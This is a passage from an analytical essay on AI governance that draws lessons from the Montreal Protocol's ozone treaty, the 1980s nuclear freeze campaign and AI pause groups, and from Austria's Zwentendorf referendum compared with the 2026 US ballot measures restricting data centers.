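Financial help lowered the threshold further. In 1990 the richer parties set up a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer ones. If a fund pays 4 of the 6 that joining costs in the example, joining becomes worthwhile once more than 55 others have joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after pressing for financial help. The fund is still running, but its budget has fallen from a record $965 million for the previous three years. In Kigali in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had put the need for those three years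 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion.

The treaty also provided for its own revision. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The new limits bind all parties without further ratification. This process probably mattered more than the original 1987 terms. Under those terms alone, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into this century.

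### What the treaty achieved

The treaty's parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades. Levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). A November report puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest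 in a decade* (2026)).

A single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. If the air had contained as much ozone-depleting chemical as it did in 2000, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger than its actual peak of 10.5 million.

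That comparison is with the year 2000, while "world avoided" studies use computer models to estimate what would have happened with no controls at all. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production would have grown by 3 percent a year. In their model, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated that, without controls, the Antarctic hole would already have been about 40 percent larger by 2013. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) added the effect on climate, since CFCs are strong greenhouse gases and ultraviolet light damages plants that absorb carbon. They estimated that uncontrolled CFCs would have caused about 2.5°C of extra warming by 2100.

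The larger figures overstate how much the treaty itself changed. They are measured against a world where nobody ever acts, although American regulators were already preparing to act and others would surely have followed as the damage grew. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs by more than the treaty required before its limits took effect, and that the treaty mostly recorded what they would have done voluntarily. However, companies also cut early when they expect a ban, so early cuts don't prove that the treaty was unnecessary. Its clearest contributions were bringing in countries that had little reason to act alone and ending production earlier everywhere.

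Enforcing the treaty has depended on measuring the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after publicity and a Chinese crackdown. The treaty still exempts chemicals used as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that much more escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

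The substitutes known as hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties extended the treaty to cover them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). For one of these gases, HFC-23, atmospheric measurements still don't match the emissions that countries report.

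### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI most resembles the CFC industry in how few companies control its supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argued that chips therefore give governments a practical way to regulate AI, since officials can detect, count and withhold them. The AI researcher Sara Hooker objected the same year that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk. Two models trained with equal computing may differ greatly in what they can do, whereas a ton of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing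 needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit on chips restrains developers less each year.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a trade rule for AI. An international body would certify countries that regulate AI adequately. Certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also withhold chips from them. The paper models this on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies, but the incentive to join works much as it did in the ozone treaty.

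Isolating countries that stay out works only if the burden of joining is modest. If a country in the earlier example lost 25 by joining, it would do better outside even when all 100 others had joined, because it would lose only 20 by staying out. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power may likewise think it would lose more by joining. Each country in the example is also small, whereas the United States and China are both too large for others to isolate easily. Alibaba's decision to train a model on its own chips shows how an excluded country can begin to supply itself.

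CFC users could also accept a replacement more easily. People wanted cold food and didn't care which gas was in the refrigerator. Buyers of advanced AI want its capabilities, and those same capabilities make it dangerous. A system that did the same work and was demonstrably safe would solve the problem, but no developer has one. No one can measure the danger of losing control of AI the way scientists measure ozone, either.

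In his later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett classed ozone protection among problems that depend on the combined effort of all countries. If countries with 5 percent of production cheat, the ozone layer heals more slowly. AI also differs from ozone because a single developer could lose control of a system, so a treaty covering two thirds of the industry could leave most of that danger in place.

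Countries also had time to start with a weak ozone treaty and strengthen it. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the signing, and another nine before rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses. The delay allowed more damage to the ozone layer, but that damage was reversible. An AI treaty could follow the same course only if clear warnings came well before irreversible harm.

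The American law of 1977 may be easier to copy than the treaty. Congress needed no foreign agreement to pass it, and the law required regulators to act on a reasonable expectation of harm instead of waiting for proof. An AI law on that model would bind only one country at first, but it could give companies the same reason DuPont had for wanting foreign competitors under the same rules.

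## The nuclear freeze campaign: a mass movement against an arms race

The nuclear freeze campaign had a mass following but failed to get what it asked for, whereas the ozone treaty succeeded even though the public paid little attention while governments negotiated it. Between 1980 and 1987, the campaign's American supporters marched, petitioned and voted for an agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. The two governments never signed one, but in December 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about whether the campaign helped bring that about.

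### From a four-page proposal to a national vote

The idea of a freeze came from Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher and doctoral student at MIT. In 1979, several peace groups were calling on the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt that applied to both sides. In her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" of April 1980, she proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. She considered the two arsenals roughly equal, so a halt would leave neither side behind and could lead to reductions later. She deliberately kept the proposal simple. In a passage quoted in Lovely's *Freeze AI!* (2026), she wrote that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because those campaigns involved technical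 arguments and one-sided measures.

Activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot that November, sooner than the movement's leaders wanted. It won in 59 of 62 towns, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Henry Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it won in 30 of the 33 towns that Ronald Reagan carried in the presidential election.

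The campaign then grew, partly because the Reagan administration began a large military buildup and some of its officials talked as if the country could survive a nuclear war. One said that everybody would make it if there were enough shovels to go around. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history.

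Ten states voted on freeze measures that fall, and nine approved them. Ballotpedia gives totals for seven:

| State | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 641,514 | 205,018 | 75.8% |
| New Jersey | 1,250,468 | 643,780 | 66.0% |
| Rhode Island | 169,660 | 119,453 | 58.7% |
| North Dakota | 139,089 | 98,882 | 58.4% |
| Michigan | 1,585,809 | 1,216,172 | 56.6% |
| California | 3,871,345 | 3,528,463 | 52.3% |
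| Arizona | 273,146 | 331,985 | 45.1% |

Massachusetts, Montana and Oregon also voted yes. Counts of the local votes differ. Two days after the November election, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982) reported wins in the District of Columbia and 29 cities and counties. Wittner later counted 37 cities and counties, with defeats in only three. According to the antinuclear group Nukewatch, about 18 million people voted in all, and 10.7 million of them supported the freeze. None of these votes bound the federal government, and California's measure only required the governor to write to Washington.

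In the summer of 1982, a freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes. After that year's election, CBS found that 55 percent of new House members favored a freeze, against 49 percent of incumbents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The campaign probably helped, but Democrats had also gained 26 seats during a deep recession, and some of those seats would have changed hands without the campaign.

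The resolution was nonbinding and left the two governments to decide when and how to freeze. Later that month, Congress released money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar resolution that fall.

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Support for a freeze had averaged 72 percent in polls the year before, so millions of people who liked the idea must have voted for a president who opposed it. The press lost interest, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE).

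### How far the campaign moved Reagan

The White House took the campaign seriously. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled a widespread view there that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Maar found memos in Reagan's presidential library that describe a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" and a group set up to fight the freeze. The memos also describe worries about losing Catholic voters, whose bishops were turning against the arms race. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

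One of those memos, dated April 16, 1982, advised against deriding people who supported the freeze. The next day, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters that he was with them. The memo may not have prompted the speech, but both fit a deliberate change of tone. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeated the line about nuclear war in a joint statement in 1985, and five nuclear powers repeated it in 2022. Most of the memos are about public relations, so they are good evidence that protest changed what the administration said but weaker evidence that it changed policy.

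In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf made the stronger claim that protest brought Reagan into arms talks earlier than he would otherwise have gone. *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article published in The New Leader at the time, warned that the freeze movement could push the White House into talks on long-range weapons before it was ready. In early April 1982, officials still said that the start of talks depended on events in Poland, then under martial law. Reagan proposed terms in May, and the talks opened in June. But he had already promised such talks in November 1981, before the freeze became a national cause, so protest probably moved the date by months at most. The talks had produced no agreement when the Soviet side broke them off at the end of 1983.

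Protest may have had more effect on what the two sides eventually agreed to. In November 1981 Reagan offered to keep new American medium-range missiles out of Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that evening that the idea for this "zero option" had come from protesters' banners. The administration made the offer to weaken the protests, and many observers thought it was meant to be refused. Still, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty adopted essentially those terms. If Burt was serious, the credit belongs mostly to protesters in Europe, where the missiles were to go, and much less to the American freeze campaign.

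David Cortright, who directed SANE during the 1980s, argued in *Peace Works* (1993) that the movement also restrained weapons spending. In 1985 Congress capped the MX at 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. Lobbying by peace groups helped, but the Pentagon also had no convincing plan to protect the missiles from a Soviet first strike, which troubled members of Congress who had no interest in a freeze.

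### The case that the treaty had other causes

Skeptics can point out that no freeze was adopted and that public support for one may have been shallow. In a Newsweek poll from March 1982, 60 percent favored a freeze, yet 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. J. Michael Hogan, in *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (1994), treated the campaign as largely a product of television-age politics.

Other historians credit Reagan. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), used declassified records and Reagan's earlier statements to argue that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since long before the freeze. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dated Reagan's turn toward conciliation to January 1984 and explained it by his growing fear of an accidental war. If she is right, it came more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev cannot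 have caused it.

Wittner's best evidence against a purely personal explanation comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. In the fall of 1983, Reagan told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that politics affected when Reagan acted on a belief he already held. It doesn't establish that the freeze campaign was responsible, because tensions with Moscow were also rising that fall.

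The treaty also depended on Soviet decisions. Gorbachev had insisted on tying a deal on medium-range missiles to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. He dropped that condition in February 1987, which opened the way to the treaty. People who stress Soviet economics rely on Soviet records such as the notes of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, which describe Gorbachev warning colleagues in October 1986 that the country would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Wittner cites a 1988 interview in an American newspaper in which Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar groups. The private warning is better evidence of his motives than the public compliment. But both explanations could be true, because even if Gorbachev needed to save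 money, he still had to believe that disarming was safe, and the activists may have helped persuade him.

George Bush went further, claiming that the Soviets could not keep up with Reagan's buildup and that listening to "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War, as ZNetwork's *It was the summer* recounts. Chernyaev's notes give that view some support. But The Press' *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* (1982) reported that the Soviet Union backed freeze proposals at the United Nations in November 1982. It may therefore have been ready to stop the race well before Gorbachev came to power. A freeze would have come earlier than the INF Treaty but left existing weapons in place. Under the treaty, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

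### Influence on policy, conduct and outcomes

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, which was the campaign's main demand. The campaign probably had some influence on smaller measures, including the House resolution, the cap on the MX and a 1992 law that suspended American nuclear tests. Senator Mark Hatfield, who had sponsored the freeze resolution ten years earlier, helped write that law. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to the law's success.

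The clearest change in conduct was in Reagan's language, and the next clearest was a somewhat earlier start to talks. The campaign may also have led to SDI, which its supporters did not want. Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, and his allies promoted missile defense as an answer to the freeze. Maar thinks SDI took away the campaign's momentum. SDI later kept Reagan and Gorbachev from agreeing to far deeper cuts at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik. Reagan had his own reasons for wanting missile defense, so the campaign may have affected only the timing of SDI.

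The campaign's effect on nuclear stockpiles is uncertain. The world total kept rising until 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000 warheads by common estimates, and then fell steeply. Warhead totals may also be a poor measure of danger. The superpowers had more than 15,000 strategic warheads, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The best point about the freeze* argued that a few thousand more or fewer mattered less than the type of weapon. The most worrying weapons were missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, since they gave each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. A freeze would have stopped new missiles of this kind, including the MX.

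If Western protest influenced Gorbachev, it did so without first changing American policy, so multiplying the three links would miss that effect and understate the campaign's influence. Some of what followed has not lasted. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was due to expire in early 2026, and in June 2025 the two countries were not discussing reductions, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025).

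### Campaigns to pause AI

The group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze, around the start of December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, AP reported. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, said a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The group started in August with veterans of climate campaigns and called a national walkout for October 20. Its education fund and three other groups have also sued in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI Systems*.

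Opponents have questioned both the idea of a freeze and the group Irreplaceable. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalled that the columnist Charles Krauthammer had called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that Irreplaceable was offering organizers $2,000 a week and had not disclosed its donors. The nuclear freeze also relied on money. Its California campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and Maar quotes an activist who complained that this did nothing to build local networks that could pressure Congress.

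Earlier campaigns for an AI pause attracted prominent supporters but did not win one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer agreed. In October 2025 the institute organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative activist Steve Bannon, according to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a permanent ban, but Congress has not passed one.

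The institute has also spent $8 million on advertisements for AI regulation. In March 2026 it joined unions, religious groups and others in backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose demands included criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

Street protest over AI has been much smaller. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, does not allow civil disobedience. Two activists who favored it formed a separate group, Stop AI (UnHerd, *Inside the AI resistance*, 2026). About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, in what PauseAI's British branch called the largest protest yet to focus only on AI's risks (*One year of PauseAI UK*).

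The AI campaigns also have to persuade different people. Governments owned the warheads, so Congress could stop a missile by refusing to pay for it. Private companies build frontier models, largely with investors' money, and the government would have to compel them to stop. But companies are vulnerable to lawsuits and to pressure from customers and employees, which could hardly have stopped a missile program.

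Forsberg also insisted on a halt by both sides. Irreplaceable's lawsuit names only American companies, so even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers free to continue unless China also agreed to stop. Such an agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear freeze. Satellites could count missile silos and seismographs could detect most underground tests, but developers can improve an AI model inside an ordinary-looking data center.

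A freeze on AI could be worth more than a nuclear freeze if it came in time. A nuclear freeze would have left the United States and the Soviet Union able to destroy each other, whereas a freeze on AI might prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable system. Twelve years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the American law suspending nuclear tests. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for binding federal rules by January 1, 2030, a little over three years after its freeze campaign began.

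## Votes against building: an Austrian nuclear plant and American data centers

Americans who voted for the nuclear freeze could only tell their government what they wanted, but voters can sometimes stop a local or national building project. Austrians did so in 1978, when they kept a finished nuclear power plant from opening. In the US congressional elections of November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers on which developers train and run AI, and chose restriction in 40 of them. Both sets of votes affected policy more directly than the freeze campaign did, but they had little effect beyond the places that voted.

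### The plant at Zwentendorf

In 1972 a group of Austrian power companies began building a 692-megawatt reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometers upstream from Vienna. They expected it to supply about a tenth of the country's electricity and planned two more plants. The reactor cost around 5.2 billion schillings, or about 1.4 billion euros in today's money. Its opponents included conservatives, left-wing groups, environmentalists and engineers who doubted it was safe. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant to open, put a law permitting nuclear power to a referendum.

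On November 5, 1978, 1,606,777 people (50.47 percent) voted against the law and 1,576,709 (49.53 percent) voted for it, on a turnout of 64 percent. The margin was 30,068 votes, so the plant would have opened if 15,035 no voters had voted yes. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, about 85 percent voted no, which was enough by itself to change the national result.

Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave people who disliked his government a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. The margin was so small that these voters may have decided the outcome, so the referendum is poor evidence of how many Austrians opposed nuclear power. The result still kept the plant closed. Kreisky stayed in office and won his largest majority the following year.

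That December, parliament unanimously banned building nuclear power plants or operating existing ones. Supporters of the plant kept trying to reverse the decision until 1985, when they failed to get a two-thirds majority in parliament and the owners began to wind up the project. The Chernobyl disaster the next year ended any serious prospect of a reversal. In 1999 parliament gave the ban constitutional force, and it still stands.

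The ban has lasted 48 years, but the vote may not account for all of them. Italians voted against nuclear power in three referendums in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, and Italy then shut its reactors. If Austria had opened Zwentendorf, it might have closed the plant at about the same time. But Switzerland kept its reactors running for decades after Chernobyl. The effect of the Austrian vote could therefore be anything from about ten years without a reactor to more than forty.

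Austria still needed the electricity, so utilities built a power station a few kilometers away at Dürnrohr. It opened in the 1980s and burned coal until 2019. Austria also imports power, some of it from reactors in neighboring countries. Replacing all of Zwentendorf's likely output with coal would have released more than four million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Whether the vote made Austrians safer depends on how one weighs that pollution against a small chance of a nuclear accident.

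The Austrian vote had little effect abroad. In February 1979 Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have given the public more control over nuclear plants, and in May they approved a milder law. World nuclear capacity more than doubled during the 1980s. Zwentendorf's owners sold spare parts to German reactors of the same design.

### What Americans voted on

The count of 41 measures comes from the National Law Review and from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Redbud Consulting, which tracks ballot measures, counted 45. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reported 47 for the year up to November 13, 46 of them limiting development.

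The trackers probably disagree partly because they count different things as measures. Ohio had more of these votes than any other state, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 25 contests there. Four were recalls of local officials who had supported data centers, and another four were nearly identical questions about rezoning land in Wilmington. Excluding the recalls and counting the Wilmington questions as one would bring the total to 18.

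The New Republic said in its headline that all ten states had voted to ban data centers, but many of the measures were much milder than bans. The Ohio results show how much the measures varied.

| Type of measure | Example | Vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Hubbard: no data centers in the city | 76% |
| Cap on power demand | Sunbury: none above 25 megawatts | 79% |
| Voter approval | Grove City: a citywide vote on any project that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day | 54.6% |
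| Reversal of an official decision | Ashville: no agreement with the developer EdgeConneX | 82% |
| Financial conditions | Perry: developers who want tax incentives must post a bond to back their promises of jobs and revenue | 87% |
| Extra review | Sprigg: a zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% |

Communities in some other states adopted temporary halts, typically of 180 days, to give officials time to write rules. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban early.

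Caps at 25 megawatts were the most common approach, especially in the Midwest. According to the National Law Review, a threshold of about this size roughly separates what the public thinks of as a normal data center from a hyperscale campus, the very large kind built by big technology companies. Critics say the number has no clear technical basis. A 25-megawatt cap would exclude most large AI projects, as MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* pointed out about a proposed statewide cap in Ohio. An AI campus under construction in North Dakota will draw 280 megawatts, more than eleven times the limit.

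The near-unanimous results partly reflect where the votes took place. Citizens started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B, and had to be organized enough to get them onto a ballot. In other places, opponents failed to get a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a petition in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed, and that a judge ruled voters in Independence, Missouri, had no right to a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed a disputed data center ordinance instead of sending it to voters, which left the council free to pass another one.

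Still, polls suggest that most other communities would have voted the same way. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 72 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported. The figure was 76 percent in the television networks' exit polls, according to MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026). Gallup found that opposition rose from 47 percent in late 2025 to 70 percent in May 2026, according to Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos*. But the questions in all these polls were about a data center nearby, and people who oppose one nearby may be happy for another town to have it.

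### Projects that the votes did not stop

Zwentendorf was complete when Austrians voted to keep it closed. American law usually protects a project much earlier. The details vary by state, but a developer that has final permits, or has begun building in reliance on them, often has vested rights, meaning that later rule changes do not apply to the project. WVXU reported that Ohio projects already permitted or under construction would largely go ahead.

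Many residents therefore vote too late to stop the project that angered them. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 in April to require public approval for large tax incentive districts. By then officials had approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and the software company Oracle, according to Bisnow. The Progressive's *Resisting the Data Center Boom* (2026) found that local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn the details only once they can do little about them.

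The restrictions may help companies that built early. According to the National Law Review, existing data centers face less competition and may command higher rents when new sites become harder to approve. A frontier developer that already has a large campus could gain an advantage over a rival that still needs one.

### Harwood, the one exception

Applied Digital is building a 280-megawatt data center campus in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 residents, at a cost of about $3 billion. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, called Harwood the one town in America that voted in favor of data centers. That description is a little misleading. Residents voted 325 to 105 to reject a city charter amendment that would have required independent technical reviews, public hearings and written findings for future large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North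 Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The amendment would not have affected Applied Digital's campus.

Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives in the town, organized the campaign for the amendment. Construction had begun less than a month after residents heard about the project in September 2025, and his group collected more than twice the required signatures in only three days. But the mayor and the regional chamber of commerce opposed the amendment. The chamber warned of higher taxes, and a councilman said that Applied Digital might withdraw its land from the city, which would then lose the tax revenue. Swartz also blamed the town's ballot wording, telling Bloomberg that "even I would've voted no".

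Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital and did not regret it. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* reports that he told Business Insider the campus would otherwise almost certainly have gone to neighboring Fargo. Fargo's mayor at the time had said instead that Applied Digital considered Fargo first and left because of its building and franchise fees. Either way, Harwood officials knew that the developer had more than one town to choose from.

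Clarksville, Arkansas, became a second exception on December 1. Its voters approved two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center already under construction, with a 65 percent cut in property tax for 30 years. About 65 percent of the roughly 1,006 voters were in favor, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer, Serverfarm, must repay the bonds. It had given the local school district $150,000, which one opponent thought had helped win people over.

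Two more votes are due this month. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, decides on a 180-day halt to new or expanded data centers of at least 2,500 square feet. On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, decides whether to ban data centers that would draw 25 megawatts or more. The Mandan measure counts the combined demand of several data centers, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing a campus into smaller ones. It could also stop a project that Stark Power has proposed there, which has not yet been approved.

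### How much the votes could delay AI

The effect on AI depends mostly on whether developers build elsewhere. A rough estimate of the delay is:

delay in years ≈ blocked capacity × (1 − share that relocates) ÷ capacity added per year

Suppose local opposition blocks 5 gigawatts of data centers, 80 percent of that capacity relocates, and the industry adds 20 gigawatts a year. The industry then loses 1 gigawatt, which it makes up in about 18 days.

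Better numbers are hard to find because many of the November measures block projects that nobody had yet proposed. The research firm Heatmap estimates that local opposition of all kinds has led to the cancellation of more than $260 billion in projects, according to Xataka. Ballotpedia News (2026) reported that a proposed 800-megawatt campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, would cost $8 billion, and the Harwood campus costs a similar amount per megawatt. At that price, $10 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would buy 26 gigawatts. But some announced prices include the chips. Nvidia's chief executive has put the full cost of an AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and at $50 billion the canceled projects come to about 5 gigawatts.

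Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that American data centers would need 74 to 132 gigawatts by 2028. Its figures imply that demand would grow by roughly 7 to 18 gigawatts a year. Nobody has measured the share that relocates, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Blocked capacity | Share that relocates | Capacity added per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 80% | 18 GW | 20 days |
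| 26 GW | 80% | 18 GW | 3.5 months |
| 26 GW | 80% | 7 GW | 9 months |
| 26 GW | 50% | 7 GW | 22 months |

The longer estimates of delay are probably too high. Heatmap's total covers far more than the November votes, and data center developers often propose several sites when they intend to build on only one, so some of the canceled projects would never have been built anyway. Frontier AI developers can also outbid other customers when computing is scarce, so a shortage would delay ordinary business software before the most advanced models. If the supply of chips limits AI more than the supply of buildings does, losing some sites may not delay it at all.

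However, the formula understates the delay in one way, because it counts projects that move as losing no time. In the first example, 4 of the 5 blocked gigawatts relocate. If they open a year late, the industry is short another 4 gigawatts until then, which puts it about 73 days further behind. Most of the delay during that year would come from the projects that moved.

By the same arithmetic, Zwentendorf mattered little to nuclear power as a whole. The world added roughly 18 gigawatts of nuclear capacity a year during the 1980s, so permanently losing Zwentendorf's 692-megawatt reactor set that growth back by about two weeks.

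Local restrictions would matter much more if they became common enough to leave developers with few places to go. That has not happened yet. According to The Progressive, the United States had more than 4,000 data centers in operation at the end of 2025 and nearly 3,000 more in progress. But resistance is spreading, and each new restriction makes it a little harder for the next project to relocate. In *Rage Against The Data Center*, Bryce (2026) counted more than 70 local rejections or restrictions in the first four months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

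A statewide rule would reach further than rules passed by individual towns. Ohio has more than 200 data centers planned or under construction, and the group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban those above 25 megawatts. The amendment missed the 2026 ballot, and the group now hopes for 2027, according to Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium on data center projects until the state has stricter rules. Even if a state blocked construction, developers could go to other states or abroad, and some of those places might supervise AI less closely.

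### Whether these were votes about AI

Most voters who gave reasons talked about effects on their own towns. In Ohio, people told WVXU's environment reporter that they feared higher electricity bills, and others mentioned noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept plans secret. Jamil Davis, an organizer for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door. Hardly anyone in these accounts mentioned losing control of an AI system or a company using one to seize power.

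Attitudes to AI probably still contributed. Bryce, who has covered local fights over energy projects for 16 years, thinks that distrust of technology companies and fear of losing jobs to AI make this opposition angrier than the opposition to wind and solar farms. In the exit polls, 57 percent of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. These people have few chances to vote on AI itself, so a vote on a data center may be the closest they get. The results don't show which voters were objecting to AI and which only wanted a lower electricity bill, just as the Austrian result didn't show which voters opposed reactors and which opposed Kreisky.

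Voters' motives matter more for what happens after a vote than for its immediate result. They made no difference to whether Zwentendorf opened, and they make no difference to whether a developer can build in Sunbury. But if voters mainly object to bills and water use, companies can win them over by paying for their own power plants and recycling their water. The National Law Review advises developers that projects with their own power supply may fare better, and that early outreach on power, water and jobs can build local support. A company that followed this advice could win the next referendum and still train the same model it had planned.

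## American AI safety laws and the 2026 midterm election

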